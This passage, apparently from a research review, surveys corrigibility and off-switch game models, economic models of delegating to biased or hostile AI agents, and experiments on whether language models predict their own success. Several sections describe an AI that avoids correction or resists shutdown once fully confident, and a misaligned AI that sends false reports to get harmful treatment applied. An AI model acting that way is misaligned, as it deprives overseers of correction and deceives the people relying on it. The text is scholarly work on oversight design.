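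This small gain depends on the question being no burden to Alice. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes the assumptions that the game has one round, that the person is rational and that giving feedback is no burden to her. It shows that small changes to the model can produce an agent that avoids correction. "Corrigible" agents let people correct them or switch them off, and CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework that includes the game. In the second hotel example, Rob should book without asking if the burden of a question on Alice is greater than 0.5.

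### When Alice can be wrong

Neth supposes that Alice sometimes rejects a hotel she would like or approves one she wouldn't. Let e be the probability of a wrong answer in either direction. In the first example, asking is worth 18(1 − e) from hotels she would like, minus 8e from hotels she wouldn't.

| Rob's credences about Alice's payoff | Book at once | Ask Alice | Error rate above which Rob should not ask |
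|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |

Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good, B the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad, and e the probability that the person judges wrongly. If acting is better than doing nothing, asking is better than acting only when e is below B/(B + G). As the agent becomes more confident that the action is good, B shrinks and this limit approaches zero, so the agent has little reason to defer to a fallible person. If it believes the action's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 99, for example, the limit is about one in ten thousand.

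A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. Suppose Alice errs 12% of the time when the hotel is worth 10 or −10 to her, but only 0.25% of the time when it is worth 30, following the logistic curve in their paper. Given Rob's credences over values from −10 to 90, she is wrong in 6.3% of cases overall, five times Neth's limit. Asking is still worth about 40.2, so Rob should ask. Whether an agent has reason to consult its principal therefore depends on how serious her mistakes are as well as how frequent.

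For credences that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot's gain from waiting as

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her answers depend strongly on what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The authors accept that waiting is sometimes wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

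If Rob's confidence is justified, it is right not to ask. But suppose Alice's payoffs really range from −40 to 60, Rob believes they range from −10 to 90, and she is wrong 5% of the time. Rob books at once, which yields 10 on average, when asking would have yielded 16.7. Neth considers this the main weakness of the approach. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they now have to give the machine correct prior credences about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

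Designers could try making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens the machine's incentive to wait, but the machine then produces less value because it becomes worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of possible actions.

### Agents that prefer not to know

Obeying Alice is also different from learning what she thinks. If she is wrong 2% of the time and Rob's credences about the hotel's value to her run from −10 to 90, obeying her is worth 39.7 and booking at once is worth 40. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide, a "no" would make it 84% sure that she would dislike the hotel. It would still book, because she would gain 45 on average if she liked the hotel and lose only 5 on average if she didn't. Good's theorem still holds, because listening never makes Rob worse off, but it doesn't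 imply that Rob will do what Alice tells it.

Neth also argues that some AI agents might prefer not to listen to a person. Lara Buchak defends a decision theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. An agent that follows this theory may refuse free evidence because the evidence could be misleading. Agents with imprecise credences can also refuse free evidence, as in Molinari's example of the painted coin. People might have good reasons to build such agents, since many people are cautious about risk and ambiguity.

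An agent may also doubt that it will update correctly, because exact conditionalisation is generally too hard to compute and any physical system can malfunction. Neth shows that an agent that assigns any positive probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in some situations.

How often this would happen depends on the size of the doubt. For a coding agent certain of reading the test correctly, running it raised the expected value by 0.6, from 4 to 4.6. If the agent misreads the result, in either direction, with probability d, the expected value of running the test is 4.6 − 3.2d, so the agent should skip the test only if d exceeds about 19%. With less doubt than that, it would refuse only information worth less than this test.

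Neth's arguments therefore refute a guarantee but don't show that refusals would be common. Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that people mislead others about their preferences often enough to make this a practical problem.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

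| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only when she has version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and waits only with the new code, the result is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a perfectly rational person can benefit when an assistant that shares her payoffs sometimes acts without asking her.

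When the assistant waits, the user also learns that the code is new. If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, it could always wait, and the pair would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can report everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision.

Partial communication has less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI send more messages can make it defer less often. With more information, the AI and the person can limit the action to a better set of cases, but this may require the AI to act without asking in some of them. Giving the person more information can also make the AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the assistant runs one type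 of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

In these examples, the person is better off, as measured by the model's payoffs, when the AI defers less. This becomes dangerous if those payoffs omit something she cares about, which Garber and colleagues think is likely. They also leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

Other machines can also put an AI that waits for a person at a disadvantage. Agents that would each defer on their own might not do so together, a problem Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. If two rival countries each have a system that predicts the other's will act without consulting anyone, each may try to act first to avoid losing an advantage.

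### When the machine has learned all it can

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can from people, it learns nothing new from their objections. If it expects to reach that point, it may also resist being switched off earlier, so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned.

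Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

Suppose we change the hotel example in the same way, so that Rob thinks Alice's payoff must be between 20 and 70, but her true payoff is −50. Rob sees no possible benefit in asking her. If she objects anyway, Rob concludes that she has made a mistake, and more evidence of the same kind won't change that conclusion, because its prior credences rule out her true payoff.

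Defenders of the approach blame the prior. They reply that a machine that gave some probability to Alice's true preferences would eventually learn them, and would be right to stop deferring when it did. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write such a prior for human values, and that people want an off switch in case the designers get it wrong. Some defenders accept that this would be a serious problem for a machine that had learned everything, but think that models of human preferences and errors can improve quickly enough to keep AI systems acceptable until then. The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to describe human values and mistakes. The critics are right about the model, because uncertainty protects people only from errors that the machine considers possible.

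Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a system should accept correction even if its code contains some errors. In *New paper*, a summary of this work, MIRI suggests seeking guarantees that need only one small, verified part of the system to be correct, rather than a whole prior or reward function.

Another response is to make deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks keeping the off switch working above the agent's task, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. The agent's deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about what people want, so it doesn't disappear as the agent learns. The drawback is that the agent must leave the switch working even when the person about to press it is wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences, and considers how to use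 limited human oversight when an agent can either act or ask.

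## Economic models of delegating to an agent whose aims are unknown

In the off-switch game, the agent wants whatever the person wants, and its only uncertainty is what that is. Economists who study delegation usually assume an agent that knows more than its principal but wants something different, and ask how much freedom the principal should give it. Most of their models vary the agent's bias in a single decision, whereas Herrmann and colleagues score whole classes of decisions.

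### Information against bias

Suppose the booking program runs on rented servers, and someone has to decide how many to rent for the weekend. The principal thinks any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right. The loss is the square of the error, so renting 20 servers too many or too few is four times as bad as being off by 10. If she decides alone, her best choice is 50, and her expected loss equals the variance of the number needed, 100²/12, or about 833.

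An AI agent can work out the exact number from traffic data, but it likes spare capacity and always rents b servers too many. Its loss is then b² every time. If V is the variance of the unknown number, the principal should delegate when

b² < V.

An agent with a bias of 25 loses 625, so she should let it decide. The cut-off is a bias of about 29.

Small biases do little harm under this rule. A bias of 5 causes a loss of only 25, or 3% of what she would lose by deciding alone.

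The agent may also be unsure how many servers are needed. If the variance remaining after it studies the data is s², and it rents b more servers than its best estimate, the expected loss is b² + s². With a bias b of 25 and a remaining standard deviation s of 15, the loss is 625 + 225 = 850, and she should keep the decision.

Usually the principal doesn't know the bias either. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, show that the expected loss from giving a fully informed agent a free hand is then

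b̄² + σ²,

where b̄ is the average bias she expects and σ² is its variance. If the bias is equally likely to be 5 or 45, the average is still 25, but the loss is 625 + 400 = 1,025. She should decide for herself, although she would have delegated to an agent that she knew had a bias of 25.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) asks which actions a principal should permit, not just whether she should delegate. The agent chooses freely from the permitted actions, called a delegation set. Such limits suit AI agents well. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out that a principal may be able to enforce limits on an AI by technical means even when the AI has information that she lacks.

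The best limit for the agent that rents 25 servers too many is a cap of 75. When the program needs fewer than 50 servers, the agent rents 25 too many, as before. When it needs more than 50, the agent rents 75, which is the average number needed in those cases. The expected loss falls from 625 to 417. A higher cap would let the agent's bias affect more decisions, while a lower one would make less use of the agent's information.

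Bergemann and colleagues prove that a cap is also the best delegation set when the bias is uncertain. In the server example, their cap would be 100 − √(b̄² + σ²), provided no possible bias is larger than the cap.

| Agent's bias | Loss with a free hand | Best cap | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 625 | 75 | 417 |
| 5 or 45, equally likely | 1,025 | 68 | 502 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 60 | 747 |
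| 30 or 50, equally likely | 1,700 | 59 | 726 |

The principal would lose 833 by deciding alone, so all four agents are worth using under a cap, but only the first is worth using without one.

The last two rows are surprising. When the agent has a free hand, uncertainty about its bias always adds to the principal's expected loss. Under a cap, however, she does slightly better with an agent whose bias might be 30 or 50 than with one whose bias is certainly 40. The cap limits the damage if the bias is 50, and she still benefits from the agent's information if it is 30. Bergemann and colleagues find that uncertainty helps the principal in this way when the average bias is more than half the cap.

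More often, she would gain by learning the bias. If she could find out whether it was 5 or 45, she would set the cap at 95 or 55 respectively, and her expected loss would fall from 502 to 417. Asking the agent doesn't help, because an agent with a bias of 45 would claim a bias of 5 to get the looser cap. Economists also study how to screen agents with tests before granting them authority. Screening works less well if the more capable agents are also more biased and can pretend to be weak.

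A cap works here because the principal knows which way the agent is biased. If the agent might also rent too few servers, she would also need to set a minimum. An agent that could go wrong in many unforeseen ways would be harder to limit.

### Delegating or listening to advice

The principal could instead ask the agent how many servers the program needs and then decide herself. This would be at least as good as delegating if the agent reported truthfully. But an agent that wants spare capacity has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal who expects this will discount its report.

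Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much advice of this kind can convey. With a bias of 10, the agent can credibly tell her only whether the program needs more or fewer than 30 servers, and she then rents 65 or 15. An agent that sees a need for exactly 30 would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the two reports. If it sees a higher or lower need, it does best by reporting truthfully. Her expected loss is 308, compared with 100 if she lets the agent decide. Once the bias reaches 25, the agent can't credibly tell her anything.

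*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal generally does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by taking its advice, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the server example, delegation is better whenever advice would convey any information. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, possibly because the agent then proposes what she will accept, which may not be what its information supports.

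It isn't clear how far this applies to AI systems. The argument requires an agent that exaggerates because it expects the principal to correct for its bias. If an AI told her the number it would rent without exaggerating, she could subtract 10 and lose nothing.

The result also depends on the kind of decision. An agent recommending how many servers to run can skew the number up or down, but merging a change is a yes-or-no choice. *Accept or Reject* finds that, when the principal has no information of her own, useful advice about such a choice leads to the same outcome as delegation. She either ignores the recommendation or follows it, and if she follows it, the agent has effectively decided.

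When an expert chooses what to investigate, asking for his advice may have an advantage over letting him decide. In the model of *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with decision authority learns which action is best for himself and takes it. If he can only advise, the decision maker discounts advice based on information about what is best for the expert. In some cases, this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both of them.

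### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Suppose a maintainer has to approve every change but has time to study only one in five. If she approves the rest whenever a coding agent recommends them, she has formal authority over all the changes, but the agent has real authority over four-fifths of them. So a rule that a person must approve everything doesn't show who has real authority.

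Aghion and Tirole also explain why a principal might give up formal authority. She loses control, but the agent has more reason to investigate its options if it knows that she won't overrule it. This benefit is probably smaller for an AI system, which can be instructed to read every file regardless of who makes the final decision. But the argument still applies to any person who shares decisions with the system.

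*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give authority to an AI or to a human employee. The AI's choices may be closer to what she wants, but the employee has less reason to learn about the options if the AI will decide. She is more likely to give the employee authority when she wants him to make an effort. She may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt a biased AI.

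An invented example shows why a better AI could be a disadvantage. An employee who decides every case gets 85% of them right. If an AI handles the easiest 70% of cases with 90% accuracy and the employee gets 80% of the rest right, the overall success rate rises to 87%. But if he stops preparing because most cases no longer reach him, and gets only half of his cases right, the rate falls to 78%. Raising the AI's accuracy to 95% would then bring the rate to only 81.5%, still below the 85% he achieves alone. A principal comparing ways of dividing authority therefore needs to know how well the person will perform under each division, and she may not be able to infer this from his past record.

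### An AI that either helps or harms

A bias of 25 servers is mild misalignment, since the agent still rents more servers when the program needs more. *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, considers an AI that wants either exactly what its principal wants or the opposite. The principal can't tell which, so she limits what the AI knows.

The 2025 version of the paper considers a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. The payoff is 1 for each patient the treatment helps, −1 for each it harms and 0 for each left untreated. All payoffs below are averages over the whole population. A designer who knows only these percentages treats nobody and gets 0.

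The designer can let the AI see an attribute that divides the patients into two groups, such as whether they carry a certain genetic marker. She knows how many patients have the marker but not how it relates to the treatment. The AI does know how it relates, and reports what share of each group would benefit. She then treats any group whose reported share is at least half. The AI can lie, but its figures have to be consistent with the overall share who would benefit, which she already knows is 40%.

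Suppose 40% of patients have the marker and they are exactly the ones who would benefit. An aligned AI reports this, the designer treats them, and the payoff is 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that nobody with the marker would benefit and that two-thirds of the others would. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report implies the same overall benefit rate and is consistent with what the designer knows. She treats the 60% without the marker, none of whom benefit, and the payoff is −0.6.

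Let w be the weight she puts on the best case, with the remaining 1 − w on the worst. Full trust is worth

0.4w − 0.6(1 − w) = w − 0.6,

so it beats ignoring the AI only if w is above 60%.

### Why rare segments limit the harm

The designer can reduce the danger by showing the AI a rarer marker. Suppose only 10% of patients carry it. A misaligned AI can claim that all of these patients would benefit, and she will treat them, for a payoff of −0.1 if none do. But it can't persuade her to treat the other 90%, because it would have to report that at least half of them would benefit. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and she knows that only 40% would benefit. An aligned AI can earn her at most 0.1 with the same marker.

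This protection works as long as fewer than 20% of patients have the marker. Above 20%, half of the remaining patients make up less than 40% of the population, so a misaligned AI can choose which part she treats. Just above 20%, the AI can have her treat nearly 80% of patients, including the entire 60% whom the treatment harms, and the worst payoff drops suddenly from about −0.2 to about −0.4.

The designer therefore has three main options, which Fudenberg and Liang call the distrust, hedge and trust points.

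| Option | Share of patients with the marker | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Best option when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | no marker shown | 0 | 0 | below 1/2 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | above 2/3 |

Full trust beats ignoring the AI once w exceeds 60%, but the designer shouldn't choose it until w exceeds two-thirds. At a weight of 62%, for example, full trust is worth 0.02, but hedging is worth 0.048.

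If the treatment helped fewer than a third of patients, there would be no hedge point. Even a marker that covered everyone who would benefit would be rare enough to stop the AI from getting the larger part treated, so the best and worst payoffs would grow at the same rate all the way to full trust.

Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading w as the probability that the AI is aligned, which is only approximately right because the best case also assumes that the marker predicts benefit perfectly. If the marker predicts nothing, an aligned AI reports this and the designer treats nobody. A misaligned AI can still tell the same lie and get her to treat 60% of patients, of whom 40% benefit, which gives her a payoff of −0.12. If the marker is equally likely to be perfect or useless, she must be more than 64% sure that the AI is aligned for fully trusting it to be better than ignoring it.

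### Fixing how many and limiting what the AI can see

The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* differs substantially from the 2025 version. The designer now fixes how many patients in each group will receive the treatment, and the AI chooses which ones. If she sets the share at 40%, the worst a misaligned AI can do is choose 40% whom the treatment harms. The worst payoff is then −0.4 instead of −0.6, full reliance on the AI is worthwhile once w exceeds 50%, and the hedge point disappears. Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer is never worse off with this arrangement than with the earlier one, because the AI no longer influences how many patients she treats.

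Fixing the number limits the harm but doesn't improve the ratio of benefit to harm. If she halves it to 20%, the best payoff falls to 0.2 and the worst rises to −0.2, so she still needs to put a weight above 50% on the best payoff.

She can improve this trade-off by limiting how informative the AI's data is. Suppose the data can identify a fifth of patients who will certainly benefit, but can't distinguish among the remaining 80%, a quarter of whom would also benefit. She lets the AI choose 20% of patients. An aligned AI picks the ones certain to benefit, for a payoff of 0.2. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick from the others, a quarter of whom benefit anyway, for a payoff of −0.1. The best payoff is the same as at the old hedge point, but the worst is only half as bad. Relying on the AI is now worthwhile when w is above one-third.

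With tighter limits, the designer can use an AI that she trusts even less. A formula in the April 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* implies that some reliance is worthwhile in this example whenever w exceeds one-sixth. But the gain is tiny when w is only slightly above one-sixth, because the AI then chooses treatment for only a few patients.

The best limits on what the AI can see depend on whether most patients in a group would benefit from treatment. If most wouldn't, the designer should let the AI see data that identify clear benefit, but may need to withhold data that identify clear harm. An aligned AI needs only the data on benefit to choose whom to treat, while a misaligned one would use the data on harm to find patients to hurt. If most would benefit, the designer should do the reverse, because the AI's useful task is then to find the few who shouldn't be treated.

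The designer should also rely on the AI at lower values of w in some groups than in others. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups, in which the treatment helps 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients. By the April formula, she should rely on the AI in the first group when w is above 10%, in the second when it is above 29% and in the third when it is above 44%. The AI is most useful where the group's success rate is close to 50%, because she can then guarantee that even its worst choices will help a fair number of patients.

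The model also applies to decisions in which harm and benefit differ in size, such as merging code. With the original payoffs, merging a sound change instead of reviewing it gains 4, and merging a broken one loses 26. Suppose 70% of changes are sound, so the principal reviews them all by default. If she lets the AI pick one change in ten to merge without review, a misaligned AI will pick broken ones, so she should let it pick only if w is above 26/30, or about 87%. If she could limit the AI's information so that at least 60% of any changes it picked were sound, its worst choices would lose an average of 8 per merge, and w would only need to be above 67%.

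But a coding agent has to read the code to judge it, and the same code reveals both sound and broken changes. The method is better suited to decisions based on separate items of data, such as test results, that a designer can supply or withhold. Even then, the designer has to know how informative the data could be without knowing how they relate to the outcome. Fudenberg and Liang assume that she can find data with any limits she chooses, and they leave open which limits are possible with real data.

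The paper also considers only two extreme types of AI, perfectly helpful and perfectly hostile. Few systems are likely to be either, and the paper leaves partial alignment as a question for future work. Its worst case combines a hostile AI with the most harmful possible relationship between the data and the outcome. A designer who uses these figures for an AI that is merely biased will probably give it too little freedom.

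### Agents that don't know their own type

Economists call an agent's aims and abilities its type, and they usually assume that the agent knows its type even if the principal doesn't. Bergemann and colleagues assume the AI knows its bias, or acts as if it did, before anyone evaluates it. In *Friend or Foe*, the AI also knows exactly how the data relate to the outcome, so an aligned AI with good data never makes an honest mistake. Neither model covers an AI that doubts its own reliability.

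This omission matters because a bias can have different causes. One agent might rent 25 servers too many because it likes spare capacity, and another because it overestimates traffic. Both errors produce a loss of 625, so the rule for squared losses treats the agents alike. But the second agent wants the right number of servers and would correct its error if it knew about it.

Suppose this second agent knows that it overestimates the need by either 5 or 45, with equal probability, but doesn't know which. It can subtract 25 from its estimate, which leaves it wrong by 20 in either case, for a loss of 400. If the same uncertain bias came from its aims, the principal would lose 502 even with the best cap. A cap of 68 would also prevent the second agent from choosing enough servers whenever the program needed more than 68.

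A principal deciding how much freedom to give an AI should find out whether its errors come from its estimates or its aims. The AI's doubts about itself can reduce the principal's losses when the errors come from its estimates, but may make no difference when they come from its aims. An AI that wants spare capacity, for example, has no reason to choose less of it when it doubts its estimates.

An agent may also be unsure of its own aims. The usual economic methods for sorting agents rely on each agent revealing its type, directly or through its choices. An AI that thinks its bias is equally likely to be 5 or 45 can reveal only that belief, which the principal already knew. Both might learn more by watching what the AI does over many decisions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* treats delegation to an AI as a relationship that changes over time, and Fudenberg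 and Liang suggest extending their model in this direction.

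## Experiments on whether AI systems can predict their own success

An AI system's self-doubt can guide delegation only if the system doubts itself more on tasks it will fail. To test this, researchers ask a system how likely it is to succeed at a task, let it attempt the task, and compare its estimate with the result. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could to some extent tell which questions they would answer correctly. In recent experiments, systems make the same kind of prediction about tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program.

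### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. After each model had attempted the tasks, the researchers asked the same model, in a separate role and under three conditions, to estimate the chance of success. In the first, the estimator could read the task and the code as it stood before the work, but couldn't change or run anything. In the second, it also saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In the third, it saw the patch and was told to look for bugs before answering.

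| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
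| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

In all three versions, the models greatly overestimated their success. The estimates made after the work had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, so each model would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

It is less clear how well the models could rank their successes above their failures. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. Only one interval lies entirely above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The results are therefore compatible with no ability to rank successes above failures, but also with a moderate ability.

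Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, even though the estimator had less information. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own, but all three models show the same pattern. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the estimator more confident. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the first estimate was 45% because the model wasn't sure of the setting's exact name. The estimator raised this to 82% after seeing a neat patch, but the patch failed.

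The researchers also asked for estimates when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the work was done. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate. Confidence dropped during 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but it dropped by about as much on tasks the models went on to solve as on tasks they failed. A principal who stopped the work whenever confidence fell would therefore have stopped many attempts that were going to succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

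Asking the estimator to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For example, one failed patch tried to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary estimate of its chance of success was 85%, but the estimator that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave an estimate of 25%.

That kind of discovery is valuable, but general pessimism would also have reduced the overconfidence. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 percentage points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so it became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Claude lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini by 5 and 18. Both seem to have found some real faults, although the differences could be due to chance. Searching for bugs also cost more than twice as much per task, at 52 cents instead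 of 23.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. The researchers counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After looking for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Did the tasks rated at least 70% succeed 70% of the time?

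A principal who totally trusts an expert about success must become at least 70% confident of success when she learns that the expert's estimate is at least 70%. If she bases her confidence on the record of past tasks, at least 70% of the tasks with estimates that high must have succeeded.

The three models' estimates fail this test badly. Together they made 84 successful attempts and 216 failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues report that ordinary estimates made after the work gave 72% of the failures at least a 70% chance of success, which is about 156 attempts if the figure covers all three models. Even if all 84 successes were rated that highly too, only 84 of the 240 highly rated attempts, or 35%, would have succeeded. Looking for bugs reduces the highly rated failures to about 97, but the success rate among highly rated attempts is still at most 84 out of 181, or 46%.

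Gemini's estimates before the work were even worse. They averaged 99% across the 100 tasks, so at least 90 of them were 90% or higher. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so it succeeded on at most 24% of those it rated that highly.

Failing at a single threshold rules out total trust. A high estimate still carries a little information, since the chance of success is 28% across all 300 attempts and at most 35% when the estimate is high. But with the payoffs used earlier for merging code, merging a change that has a 35% chance of being sound loses 16 on average, while sending it to a perfect reviewer loses 0.5.

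### What rescaling can repair

Platt scaling is a common way to correct an overconfident agent's estimates. It uses past results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT made after doing the work, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

The corrected estimates were no better at separating good patches from bad ones. Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

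When an agent is this poor at telling its successes from its failures, calibrated estimates must stay close to its average success rate. Suppose GPT's estimates followed bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, with an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%. After a perfect correction, nearly all of them would lie between about 20% and 50%. None would come near 86.7%, the confidence needed to merge a change without review, so the principal would send everything to the reviewer. The correction would keep her from trusting the agent too much, but it wouldn't identify any patches the agent could safely merge without review.

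The error of 0.01 is also probably an underestimate. On 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically miss by about four percentage points by chance. An error of only one point suggests that the researchers fitted the curve to the same tasks they used to test it.

### Models that choose which jobs to accept

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found clearer evidence that models can discriminate between tasks they will solve and tasks they won't. They asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The models had to answer without reasoning first, because otherwise they could have solved the task and reported the result. All of them were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. This result is less likely to be luck than Kaddour and colleagues'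 result, because it comes from more than ten times as many tasks. More capable models weren't generally better at discriminating, although successive Claude models did improve.

A second experiment tested whether the models could use these predictions to make money. Each model received a series of nine contracts and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned one dollar and an incorrect one lost a dollar. The model saw the result of each accepted contract before the next offer. The researchers ran 512 such series, and half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect predictor would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

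OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its earnings were close to zero. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not.

An invented example shows how this is possible. A model that accepts 97% of the contracts it can fulfil and 90% of those it can't earns 3.5 cents per offer. If it required more confidence before accepting, it might take 70% of the contracts it can fulfil and 30% of those it can't, and earn 20 cents per offer. It would still rank the contracts in the same order, so the gain comes entirely from the higher threshold.

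The contracts may make the models look better at judging which tasks they can solve than they would be in ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that none of them had. Success should be easier to predict on these tasks than on a mixture that includes tasks a model can only just manage.

### Rational choices based on wrong estimates

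Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions were consistent with their stated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a cut-off estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, but did badly because the estimates were too high.

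The evidence for rationality is weaker than it first appears. Each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same reply, with the estimate first, which would encourage it to make the two agree. The researchers also worked out how much utility each model assigned to its profits and found that more money always meant more utility, as one would expect of a rational agent. But their method guarantees this result. If p is the cut-off when the model has w dollars, and u is its utility, they assume that

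p · [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) · [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

For any p between 0 and 1, if the last dollar added utility, the next one must too. The real evidence is that a consistent cut-off exists.

The cut-offs were generally above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as aversion to risk, since the possible gain and loss were equal. Another possible explanation is that the models were discounting their own estimates, because the instructions told them that failing at an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. A model that has failed half the time when it gave itself an 80% chance of success might accept only contracts for which its estimate is above 80%. In that case, the probability it reports is higher than the one it acts on, and a principal would learn more from whether it accepts a job than from the percentage it gives.

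### Confidence that grows during a task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models or model versions attempt 499 software repairs, using up to 70 commands for each. After every command, the models updated their estimates of whether they would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that could reason at length before acting predicted their success no better than the others.

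Early in the work, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would go on to solve, so they became better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. Their confidence in the failing attempts then slowly caught up, and this ranking became less accurate than it had been at the start. A principal deciding whether to interrupt such a model would have done better to use its early estimates than its later ones. Several Sonnet models' rankings recovered when the researchers asked the models to reflect on the finished work.

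Confidence rose in this experiment but fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues told the estimator to look for signs of confusion. If so, whether an agent grows more or less confident during a job may depend on how someone asks the question, and a principal shouldn't rely much on such a change without a record from the same set-up.

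### Do larger models know themselves better?

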